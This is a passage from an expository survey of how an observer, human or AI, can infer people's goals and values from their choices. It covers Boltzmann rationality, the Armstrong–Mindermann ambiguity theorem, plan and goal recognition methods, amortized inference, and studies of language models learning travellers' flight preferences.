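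The assumption distorts inferences about values when someone misjudges a risk. Suppose a traveller pays $40 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $2,000. The expected loss is $20. An observer who assumes that the traveller calculated correctly must conclude that the loss would feel like losing at least $4,000. But the traveller may only have overestimated a small risk, as people often do.

Liu and colleagues tested their models in 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Later studies of strategic games point in a similar direction. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. A player who expects random numbers, averaging 50, picks 33. One who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and continuing this reasoning forever leads to 0, but real players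 stop early. In one classic experiment with 18 players, students averaged 29, so the winning number was about 19, and anyone who picked 0 because they assumed the others were perfectly logical lost.

The first version of the study put five 2024 models through 16 such experiments, 50 times each. All but a small Llama model generally chose lower numbers than people had. The version published in late 2025 included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost by playing "too smart". They picked higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists, so they adjusted to their opponents but still overestimated them.

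Two details weaken this interpretation. In the first version, the prompt described each model as having the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a low number might partly reflect how the model played that role. The low numbers also evidently didn't come from flawless logic, because the models failed to infer that with only two players the lower number always wins, which means 0 can't lose.

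Other recent studies test how models themselves choose, which is only indirect evidence about how they see people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and a matched group of people. Reasoning models chose almost rationally however the researchers presented the gambles, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for much of the difference. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that in the number game, each model reasons to a fixed depth that depends on its size. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that models playing Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma use familiar human rules of thumb, but more rigidly than people do. If models assume that people choose as they do, better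 reasoning could make them worse at interpreting people who reason badly.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine both how a person chooses and what they value from behaviour alone. An observer therefore can't avoid all these assumptions by learning both from behaviour.

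They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The result, $\pi$, specifies what the person would do in every possible situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely and can predict everything the person will ever do. Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for each one there is a planner that produces exactly this behaviour. For a traveller who always books the cheapest flight, the possibilities include these:

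| What the traveller values | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|
| Low prices | Picks the best option |
| High prices | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing at all | Books the cheapest flight regardless |
| Performing each act they in fact perform | Does whatever is most rewarding right now |

The second row is the reversed pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. If this planner receives the opposite reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

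$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The same thing happens in the Boltzmann formula for a single choice, where a $\beta$ of −2 with the values reversed gives the same 90% of healthy lunches as a $\beta$ of 2 with the true values. An assistant that believed the reversed explanation would try to find the traveller the most expensive flight.

When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, since it adds only two minus signs.

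The last two rows do even better. A description of a planner and a reward function determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. "Wants nothing and does this" is barely longer than that minimum, so it is among the simplest explanations. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule it out.

The true explanation is probably longer. It has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number raises what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer, but they offer this as a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. But the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough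 to show that an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

Opposite values can also lead to the same behaviour in ordinary life. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she stays in although Bob is betting confidently. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would reveal which she wants only if one assumes that she then acts sensibly on her wants, which is the kind of assumption in question. Looking at how she reasons could also reveal it, provided the observer can tell which of her thoughts are about cards and which are about Bob.

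People do infer each other's values, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. Boltzmann rationality with a positive $\beta$ is such an assumption, and it rules out the traveller who seeks the worst flight. The theorem is therefore partly a defence of simple choice models, because it shows that an observer has to assume something about how people choose, though it leaves open how much.

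### Learning how people choose

Shah and colleagues tested two ways of assuming less about how people choose. In the first, the observer watches people pursue goals it already knows, learns how they choose, and uses this to infer unknown goals. In the second, the observer starts by assuming only that people choose nearly perfectly, and adjusts this assumption to fit their behaviour while inferring what they want.

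Twelve programs simulated people walking around small grids with rewards on some squares. One planned perfectly, and others gave in to temptation, misjudged risks or looked only a few steps ahead. Half also made random mistakes. A neural network that imitates planning then inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known goals, 7,000 of these came with the correct rewards. The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that someone could collect by relying on the network's inferences.

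| Assumption about how the walker chooses | All 12 walkers | Perfect walker | Walker with random slips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned, starting from nearly perfect | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned from known goals | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |

Both ways of learning beat both fixed assumptions on average. Of the fixed assumptions, Boltzmann rationality was much safer, because allowing for slips that never happened reduced the reward moderately, while ignoring real slips reduced it far more. When Shah and colleagues let the network learn the planner and the rewards together without starting from nearly perfect choice, the result fell to 2.6%, roughly as one would expect from the theorem.

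A drawback of learning is that a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. For the perfect walker, an exact planner achieved 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known goals. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning, but their figures support that only for walkers who didn't slip. Over all twelve walkers, the exact planner, which assumed nearly perfect choice, averaged 71.9%, well below the networks that learned.

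Learning from known goals also requires people to choose in the same way when the observer does not know their goals. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and the person with the lunches and pensions violates it. An observer who learned their $\beta$ from lunches would still underestimate how much they value the pension. Estimating beliefs along with preferences, as Evans and colleagues do, does not remove the ambiguity either, because an unknown belief is another possible explanation for a choice. Rawat and Rust, whose survey covers both beliefs and preferences, say that economists and engineers still face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

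A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer if the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer where that reward is.

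Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn which option the viewer likes best, but generally nothing about how much they like the others. Someone who always watches thrillers might detest comedies or like them just as much as thrillers, and would behave the same in both cases.

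The observer can learn more if the viewer's choices approach Boltzmann rationality, because the viewer's remaining mistakes show how close the other options are in value. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the viewer will eventually pick thrillers over comedies 90% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in value of 2.20. The viewer first watches ten of each to find out what they like. After 100 films, they have picked thrillers 82% of the time, and the observer infers a difference of 1.52. After 1,000 films, they have picked thrillers 89.2% of the time, and the observer infers 2.11. Unlike the error about the pension, this one disappears with more data, because the early experiments make up a shrinking share of the choices. But the observer has to know $\beta$ already, because the method divides by it.

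## Simulating a person's planning on a small budget

A client in London asks the travel agent for a train ticket to Paris and doesn't say where she is going after that. Paris is on the way if she is heading for Lyon, but a detour if she is heading for Amsterdam. To use the booking as evidence of her destination, the agent has to predict what someone heading for each city would do, which means planning a trip to each. Using the Boltzmann formula also requires these plans, because the value of a ticket to Paris depends on the rest of the journey.

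Researchers have found several ways to do less planning, nearly all of them designed for inferring goals.

### Comparing two plans for each goal

A *planner* is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to infer goals with an ordinary planner. For each candidate goal $G$, the observer runs the planner twice, once to find the cheapest plan that fits the observed actions $O$, and once to find the cheapest plan that doesn't. If these plans cost $c(G,O)$ and $c(G,\neg O)$, the likelihood is

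$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O)]}}$$

Suppose the client can reach Lyon in 5 hours via Paris, or in 7 hours by the best route that avoids Paris. Amsterdam takes 7 hours via Paris and 4 hours otherwise. If $\beta$ is 1 per hour, the ticket to Paris has a likelihood of 0.88 if she is going to Lyon and 0.05 if she is going to Amsterdam. With equal priors, the probability that she is going to Lyon is 0.95.

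An earlier version of the method kept a goal only if the observed actions lay on a perfectly efficient route to it, so one small detour could rule out the right goal. In the 2010 version, a detour only makes a goal less likely.

The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the person and the observer know the starting situation. It also needs two complete plans for every goal. Finding them is easy with two cities, but in a complicated task, finding even one plan can take minutes.

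### Counting unavoidable steps

Anyone who takes a train from London to Paris has to go through the Channel Tunnel. Planning researchers call this a *landmark*, a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to infer a person's goal without running a planner. Its program works out the landmarks for each goal once, then marks them as reached while the person acts. If it detects the person reaching a late landmark, it also marks the earlier ones that it failed to detect.

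In one example, someone is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The observer sees them take E off A and put it on D. The program divides each goal into parts and averages the share of landmarks reached for each part. RED has four parts:

- R has nothing on top of it (1 of 1 landmark reached).
- R is on E (1 of 3).
- E is on D (3 of 3).
- D is on the table (1 of 3).

RED averages about 0.67, compared with 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD, so the program correctly picks RED. But SAD scores higher than BED even though E now sits on D, where SAD needs A. This is partly because S started with nothing on top of it, so SAD gets full marks for one part before anyone has moved anything. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) found in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* that leaving out landmarks already true at the start improves the results.

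In tests on 15 kinds of task, Pereira and colleagues' method took at most about 0.7 seconds to recognise a goal. A planner-based method from 2009, which only estimates the cost of each plan, took up to 25 seconds, and the 2010 method often reached the 20-minute time limit.

Accuracy is harder to compare because each method returns a list of likely goals and counts as correct if the right one is on it, which is more likely with a longer list. The table shows how often the list included the right goal, the average length of the list and the time taken. The landmark method here keeps every goal that scores within ten percentage points of the best.

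| Task | Actions seen | Landmark method | 2009 planner-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 79%, 4.0 goals, 0.16 s | 87%, 3.6 goals, 1.7 s |
| Stacking blocks | 70% | 96%, 2.5 goals, 0.20 s | 98%, 1.8 goals, 3.7 s |
| Moving containers at a dock | 30% | 95%, 3.6 goals, 0.55 s | 81%, 3.3 goals, 3.0 s |
| Moving containers at a dock | 100% | 100%, 1.7 goals, 0.62 s | 68%, 1.7 goals, 25 s |

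The landmark method is much faster but somewhat less accurate in the block task, and both faster and more accurate in the container task, where plans are much longer. It does worst when the observer has seen very little. After 10% of the actions in the block task, its top-scoring goal was right only about 40% of the time, because the person had reached few landmarks that distinguished the goals.

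Pereira and colleagues also proved that an observer who sees every action of a successful plan will always rank the right goal first, possibly tied with others. The proof doesn't cover plans that fail. One version of their method even discards a goal as soon as the person can no longer reach it, although a traveller who loses her passport on the way to the airport still wants to go to New York.

### Searching only as far as the person does

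People rarely plan a whole trip before setting out. A tourist with two weeks in Italy might book a flight and three nights in Rome and decide the rest there. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model people as planning this way to infer their goals. Their algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, is a particle filter with a fixed list of candidate goals.

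The algorithm assumes that a person searches for a plan, but stops after examining a limited number of possible situations. The limit varies at random and averaged 38 in the main tests. The person carries out the partial plan they have found, and searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. During the search, each situation $s$ gets a score $f(s)$, which adds the cost of getting there to a rough guess of the distance still to go. The person is more likely to explore situations with low scores:

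$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto e^{-f(s)/\gamma}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and one of two situations looks a step worse than the other, the person explores the worse one first 12% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, they almost never do. This is the same exponential rule as in Boltzmann rationality, but here the randomness affects the person's planning. Once they have a plan, they follow it exactly, so even a few actions can be strong evidence of which plan they have.

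The observer then works as follows:

1. Draw a set of hypotheses from the prior, about ten for each goal. Each consists of a goal and a plan, which is empty at first.
2. When the person acts, check whether each hypothetical plan already covers that moment. If it doesn't, run one short search to extend it.
3. Reweight the hypotheses by how well they predicted what happened, and resample them when a few hold most of the weight.

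The second step reduces how much planning the observer has to do. If a hypothetical plan covers the next eight actions and the person follows it, the observer doesn't need to plan again for that hypothesis until the ninth. An optional extra step helps with people who change course. It can bring back a discarded goal that now looks close, or return to the point where a plan stopped matching the person's actions and plan again from there.

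Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes Boltzmann rationality and tries to calculate the value of every situation for every goal before the person moves. The table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first when the person was three-quarters of the way through, and its average computing time per action.

| Task | Possible situations | Plan search | Inverse reinforcement learning |
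|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger (3 goals) | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s |
| Fetching a gem behind locked doors (3 goals) | about $10^5$ | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s |
| Spelling one of five words with blocks | about $10^5$ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Attacking computer servers (20 goals) | about $10^{30}$ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

In the taxi task, the full calculation is small enough to finish, and it is faster and more accurate than plan search. In the gem and server tasks, it does no better than guessing because it runs out of steps before reaching useful values. When the researchers specified in advance which situations would come up, information a real observer can't have, the full calculation overtook plan search, with 80% for gems, 96% for words and 100% for servers. Most of plan search's advantage in this table therefore comes from finishing in time rather than from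 a better model of people. The test also favoured plan search, since the researchers generated the inefficient behaviour with the same model of limited planning that the observer used.

### A gem locked out of reach

The gem task also shows how a model that uses less computation can be more accurate even when time is not limited. A player walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one run, the player wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. The player picks up a key, walks past two others and opens the first door. The player now has no key for the next door and can't get another, so the blue gem is out of reach.

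As soon as the player turns towards the door, plan search infers that they want the blue gem, and it keeps that conclusion after the blunder. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the red gem throughout, even with advance knowledge of the relevant situations. Another method tested, adapted from Ramírez and Geffner, compares the length of the player's route with that of the best possible route. It was usually the most accurate method in the four tasks, but it took up to 30 times as much computation per action as plan search. It also assumes that every goal remains achievable, so after the player opened the door it gave all three gems the same probability, including one it had already ruled out.

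The difference comes from how each method assumes someone who wants the blue gem would plan. A perfect planner would never waste the key, so an observer who assumes perfect planning takes the open door as evidence against the blue gem. But a player who looks only a few steps ahead opens the door because it leads towards the gem. Suppose half of the players who want the blue gem would make this mistake, while only 2% of those who want the red gem would open that door. Opening it then multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 25. An observer who gives the mistake zero probability permanently rules out the blue gem, even though it is the player's goal.

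Short simulations help here because they stop about where the player stopped thinking, so they reproduce the player's mistake. They help less if the player thinks differently than the simulation assumes. When simulated players in the word task judged their progress by counting how many conditions they had met, plan search found the right goal only 43% of the time because it assumed a better measure. With five human volunteers, it found the right goal 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the word task, which is encouraging but based on very few people.

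### Whether people allow for bad planning

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested whether human observers understand such blunders. They extended the plan-search model so that a person can briefly confuse the goal with something similar, such as a misspelling, or carry out the wrong action by accident.

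In the first experiment, the researchers analysed answers from 18 people who watched 16 runs of the gem task. In one run, the player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and gets stuck at the second. When the first door opened, participants concluded that the player wanted the red gem, although they could see that the player would never reach it. At that moment, the Boltzmann model assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to the yellow gem, the only gem the player could still reach without a key. Over all 16 runs, the full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87.

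In the second experiment, 27 people watched someone stack blocks to spell one of five given words. When the tower read "paer", participants inferred that the word was "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, since it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants'.

Simpler models did as well or slightly better in some cases. In the gem task, models that allowed only for accidental actions fit people's judgments of those actions slightly better. In the word task, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes that the person corrected within one or two moves, since an observer can easily mistake these for slips. Modelling someone's planning seems to matter most when a bad plan lasts a while or can't be undone.

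When there was a mistake, 81% of participants noticed it in the gem task and 70% in the word task, but they correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer a goal correctly without knowing what went wrong. They may not use anything like the algorithm, which used 100 hypotheses per goal in these experiments. Alanqary and colleagues leave open how people reach such conclusions so quickly.

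### Estimating how much someone thinks

All these simulations depend on how far ahead the observer assumes the person looks, which the observer can try to learn from behaviour. Suppose a client books the night train to Vienna whenever it appears on the first page of search results, but flies when finding the train would mean searching three websites. The train is equally good in both cases, so Boltzmann rationality with a fixed $\beta$ predicts the same choice. A model that includes the effort of searching can explain both choices with the same preference for the train.

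Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking, $b$, as something to infer along with the reward function:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \sum_b P(b)\,P(a \mid s, R, b)$$

The observer has to simulate the person at every possible budget, but can often do this in a single run. Many planning methods are *anytime algorithms*, which have a usable answer at every stage and improve it as they continue. Simulating budgets of 1 to 20 steps separately would take 210 steps, but one 20-step run of an anytime algorithm produces all twenty answers.

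Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated walkers in mazes that planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their method predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered the walkers' budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model estimated about the same $\beta$ for all the walkers, so its estimates didn't distinguish short-sighted walkers from far-sighted ones. These were ideal conditions, since the walkers planned exactly as the method assumed.

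With real people, the gains were small or absent. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, all the methods were right 83% to 84% of the time. In chess, the new method predicted about 44.2% of moves, and the best existing method predicted between 43.6% and 43.8%. The estimated budgets were still plausible, since they were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. But every chess player had the same known goal, winning, so these results show that an observer can estimate how much people think when it already knows what they want, which is easier than inferring both.

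### A driver who ignores ice

A person can also plan carefully with an incomplete picture of the situation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who pays attention to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. The probability that the driver attends to a particular set of objects $C$ is

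$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{V(s,C) - |C| + H(s,C)}$$

$V(s,C)$ is how well the trip actually goes if the driver plans with only those objects in mind. Subtracting the number of objects, $|C|$, represents the effort of attending to them. $H$ adds a personal bias for or against noticing each kind of object.

In the simplest simulation, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice does no harm by itself, but a car on ice slips to the left or right with a total probability of 0.4. If each icy patch has an obstacle on one side, the car hits it with probability 0.2. Ignoring the ice therefore loses an average of 2 points beside a cone and 20 beside a parked car. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, attending to a patch has to be worth more than 11 points, so the driver will usually overlook the ice beside the cone and notice the ice beside the car. With a bias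 of −100, the driver will overlook both.

An observer who assumes that the driver saw everything will badly misjudge what the driver cares about. If a detour around the ice beside the parked car would have taken 2 points' worth of extra driving, the driver seems to this observer to have accepted a 20% risk of a crash to save 2 points. That makes sense only if the driver considers a crash less than 10 points bad, when the driver actually considers it 100 points bad.

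Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether a different reward function could at least reproduce such behaviour. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true rewards. The algorithm could then add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the amount of noise and how much the driver valued the future. The best fit was poor. The original driver used two icy patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted driver visited one and mostly avoided the other, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Here, an observer could take the poor fit as a sign that something was wrong with the model.

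The method could sometimes recover attention biases from behaviour. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated biases about cones and ice well but had trouble with parked cars, because hitting one is so bad that nearly every driver watches for them, whatever their bias. A later test used ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads and 215 simulated drivers, whose biases concerned the direction and movement of other vehicles. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to estimate these biases reliably. The inference took three and a half minutes on a laptop, after an hour of preparation on a more powerful machine.

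No human drivers took part, and the observer knew the rewards from the start. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work. Someone trying to infer values faces that harder problem, and behaviour may not provide enough information to solve it. A client who never looks at connection times and one who doesn't mind missing a flight could make identical bookings, but only the first would want the agent to warn her about a 40-minute connection.

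## Replacing the calculation with a trained model's guess

In *amortized inference*, a system trains on many cases until it can go directly from evidence to a conclusion. For example, an experienced travel agent can see a client's three cheap bookings and know what to offer next without simulating the client's plans, because years of earlier clients have taught the agent which bookings go with which wishes. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the price of a machine over the years it is in use.

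$$q_\phi(R \mid a, s) \approx P(R \mid a, s)$$

Exact inference combines the evidence with a model of the person from scratch every time. The trained function $q_\phi$ takes only the evidence, because training has already built a model of people into its adjustable settings, $\phi$. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes algorithms that do computation beforehand in this way so that they can then answer a wide range of questions quickly.

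Training a model saves computation only if it is used on enough cases. Exact inference in the 800-word version of Block Words took 800,000 steps of search. If training took 100 million steps and each trained guess took 1,000, training would reduce the total number of steps after 126 games. A large travel agency sees that many clients in a week, but someone trying to understand one unusual friend may never need that many guesses.

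Guessing the answer in one step, instead of working towards it, also adds error. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of research on vision, calls this error the *amortization gap* and distinguishes it from the error that comes from choosing a simplified form for the answer. A system can narrow the gap by refining its first guess, but this takes more computation on each case.

### Reusing an earlier conclusion

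The simplest way to reuse computation is to remember an answer. Most inference algorithms don't, so answering the same question again takes just as much work. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people remember and reuse their answers.

They told 146 people that an enemy was trying to bribe the officers of an army. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal, and the general at the top defects with probability 0.5. An easier question gave the choices of two subordinates and asked about the officer directly above them. A harder question asked about the general, and the answer to the easier one was a step towards it. For example, if both subordinates defect, the officer above them has defected with probability 0.84. Someone who remembers that figure can quickly work out what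 it implies about the general:

$$0.7 \times 0.84 + 0.3 \times 0.16 \approx 0.64$$

People's answers to the easier question correlated with their answers to the harder one (0.28) when the easier question came first, but there was no significant correlation when it came second. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar question, if they had already answered the easier one.

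These experiments tested predictions about loyalty from stated probabilities, not inferences about values. But the correlation also shows that reusing a stored answer can carry its mistakes into later ones. A travel agent who has wrongly concluded that a client values money will use that conclusion again when the client asks for a hotel.

### Mistakes in unfamiliar cases

Storing answers works only for questions that come up again. A trained system has to generalise, and if its capacity is limited, it will fit common cases better than rare ones. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes a 2020 test of this idea by Dasgupta and colleagues. One group of people practised on inference problems in which the evidence was highly informative but the *base rates*, or priors, were not. Another group practised on problems with weak evidence and informative base rates. This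 difference in practice led the groups to answer the same test problems differently. The first group had learned to nearly ignore base rates and made errors when they mattered, while the second made errors when the evidence was strong.

A travel agent could learn to under-react in the same way. Suppose an agent has mostly served business travellers whose employers choose the fares. The agent can infer little about what these clients want from their bookings, so it learns to rely on the type of client instead. Then a holidaymaker arrives, and the agent assigns a probability of only 0.2 that she values money rather than time. She books three cheap flights. With $\beta$ at 1, as in the earlier examples, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.83. If the agent gives the bookings a third of their proper weight, the probability rises only to 0.40. The agent then keeps offering her fast flights,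 and serving more business travellers would strengthen its habit of underweighting bookings.

### Learning a traveller's tastes in five rounds

Language models are the most widely used amortized systems. They have learned a lot from their training text about what people want, but an assistant also has to learn what one user wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this with flight bookings.

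In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then found out which one the user chose. The flights differed in price, duration, number of stops and departure time. For each feature, a user strongly or weakly preferred high values, strongly or weakly preferred low values, or had no preference. That makes $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users, excluding the one with no preferences at all. With so few candidates, a program could carry out exact Bayesian inference, and its performance could serve as an upper limit. After each round, the researchers tested every assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

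| Assistant | Right after one round | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The 720 people who played the assistant improved by eight percentage points over the five rounds, while most of the language models learned little or nothing after the first round. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did describing the flights only in numbers or extending the task to 30 rounds.

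The models did poorly partly because they didn't make good use of what they had inferred. Qiu and colleagues also had the user ask the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the user seemed to care about each feature. A program that picked flights using Gemma's ratings was right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for Gemma itself.

### Why guesses taught better than correct answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further, using 6,240 five-round conversations. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommended the flight that exact inference favoured at that point, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often Gemma, trained only on flights, was right after five rounds.

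| Task | Before training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Wrong answers can teach a model better than right ones because the right ones are sometimes unpredictable. Before the first round, for example, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user will choose, but a model trained on correct answers still has to imitate that choice. Suppose ten users have made the same bookings so far, and seven of them will take the cheap flight next while three will take the fast one. Under oracle teaching, the model trains on seven conversations that end with the cheap flight and three that end with the fast one, although the evidence in all ten is identical. Under Bayesian teaching, it trains on ten recommendations of the cheap flight. The model can learn how to get from the evidence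 to the recommendation because the recommendation depends only on the evidence.

Random variation in the correct answers is probably only part of the problem, because adding examples should reduce its effect, and Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more. They think the Bayesian guesses teach a model to stay uncertain and keep revising. The trained Gemma, unlike the untrained one, also learned more from flights that differed in a single feature, which provide more information about what the user wants.

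Training took about an hour per model on four specialised chips. The researchers could then use the model for shopping, where they couldn't easily list every possible preference and so had no exact calculation. This is the best case for amortized inference, in which an exact calculation in a small, artificial setting is used to train a model whose guesses also work outside it.

Every method did worse with real users than with simulated ones. When 500 people stated their preferences and then chose flights, their choices often didn't match what they had said. The Bayesian-taught models did better than the exact program that had taught them, because the program assumed that users always choose the best flight for them, so a single careless choice would permanently rule out their true preferences. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve. They apparently relied on common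 tastes, such as a liking for low prices. An assistant like this serves typical travellers well but keeps misjudging those who are willing to pay more.

### Whether the trained model has beliefs and uses them

Gemma's recommendations after training could come from tracking what the user wants or from some trick that works for flights. To find out which, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the trained models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. They checked whether the models act like the exact program, represent the same beliefs, base their recommendations on those beliefs, and turn beliefs into recommendations in the right way.

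The Bayesian-taught Gemma agreed with the exact program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught version. When they disagreed, the Bayesian-taught model usually favoured the program's second choice, as would be expected if its estimate of the user's preferences was roughly right.

The researchers trained *probes*, simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity, to look for beliefs about what the user wanted. The probes could recover these beliefs from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one. They recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

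A network can contain information without using it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the models' beliefs about users' preferences. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations with users who had a strong preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended that average into a different conversation. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief required it and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-taught model passed this test 77% of the time. The oracle-taught model passed 52% of the time, close to chance, which suggests that it made little use of the beliefs the probes had found. Adding random activity of the same strength barely affected the recommendations.

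The researchers swapped beliefs between the models to separate the quality of the beliefs from how well each model used them. Given the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, the oracle-taught model's score rose from 52% to 61%, still well short of the Bayesian-taught model's 77%, so better beliefs explain only part of the difference. The researchers then fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the exact program rose from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught model and from 69% to 78% for the oracle-taught one. The Bayesian-taught model therefore already made nearly full use of its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves.

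Correcting those beliefs from outside would be difficult. Changing the network at a single point had no effect on the recommendation. To change it, the researchers had to alter eight layers at once, over more than 30 positions in the text. These findings come from one small model from 2024 and its close relatives, on a task with 624 possible users.

### Adding up evidence in newer models

Far stronger models have appeared since Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how well models that reason at length would do. When every booking is equally informative, Bayes' rule amounts to counting how many more cheap flights than fast ones the client has booked. *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) tests this part of the task in its simplest form on seven newer open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The models saw a sequence of letters, one per turn, and had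 to say which of two letters had come up more often.

When the models answered directly, they gave the most recent letters far more weight than the rest, and in most conditions they scored worse than an uninformed guess on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. They did better when they reasoned first, and gave every letter nearly the same weight. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down a count.

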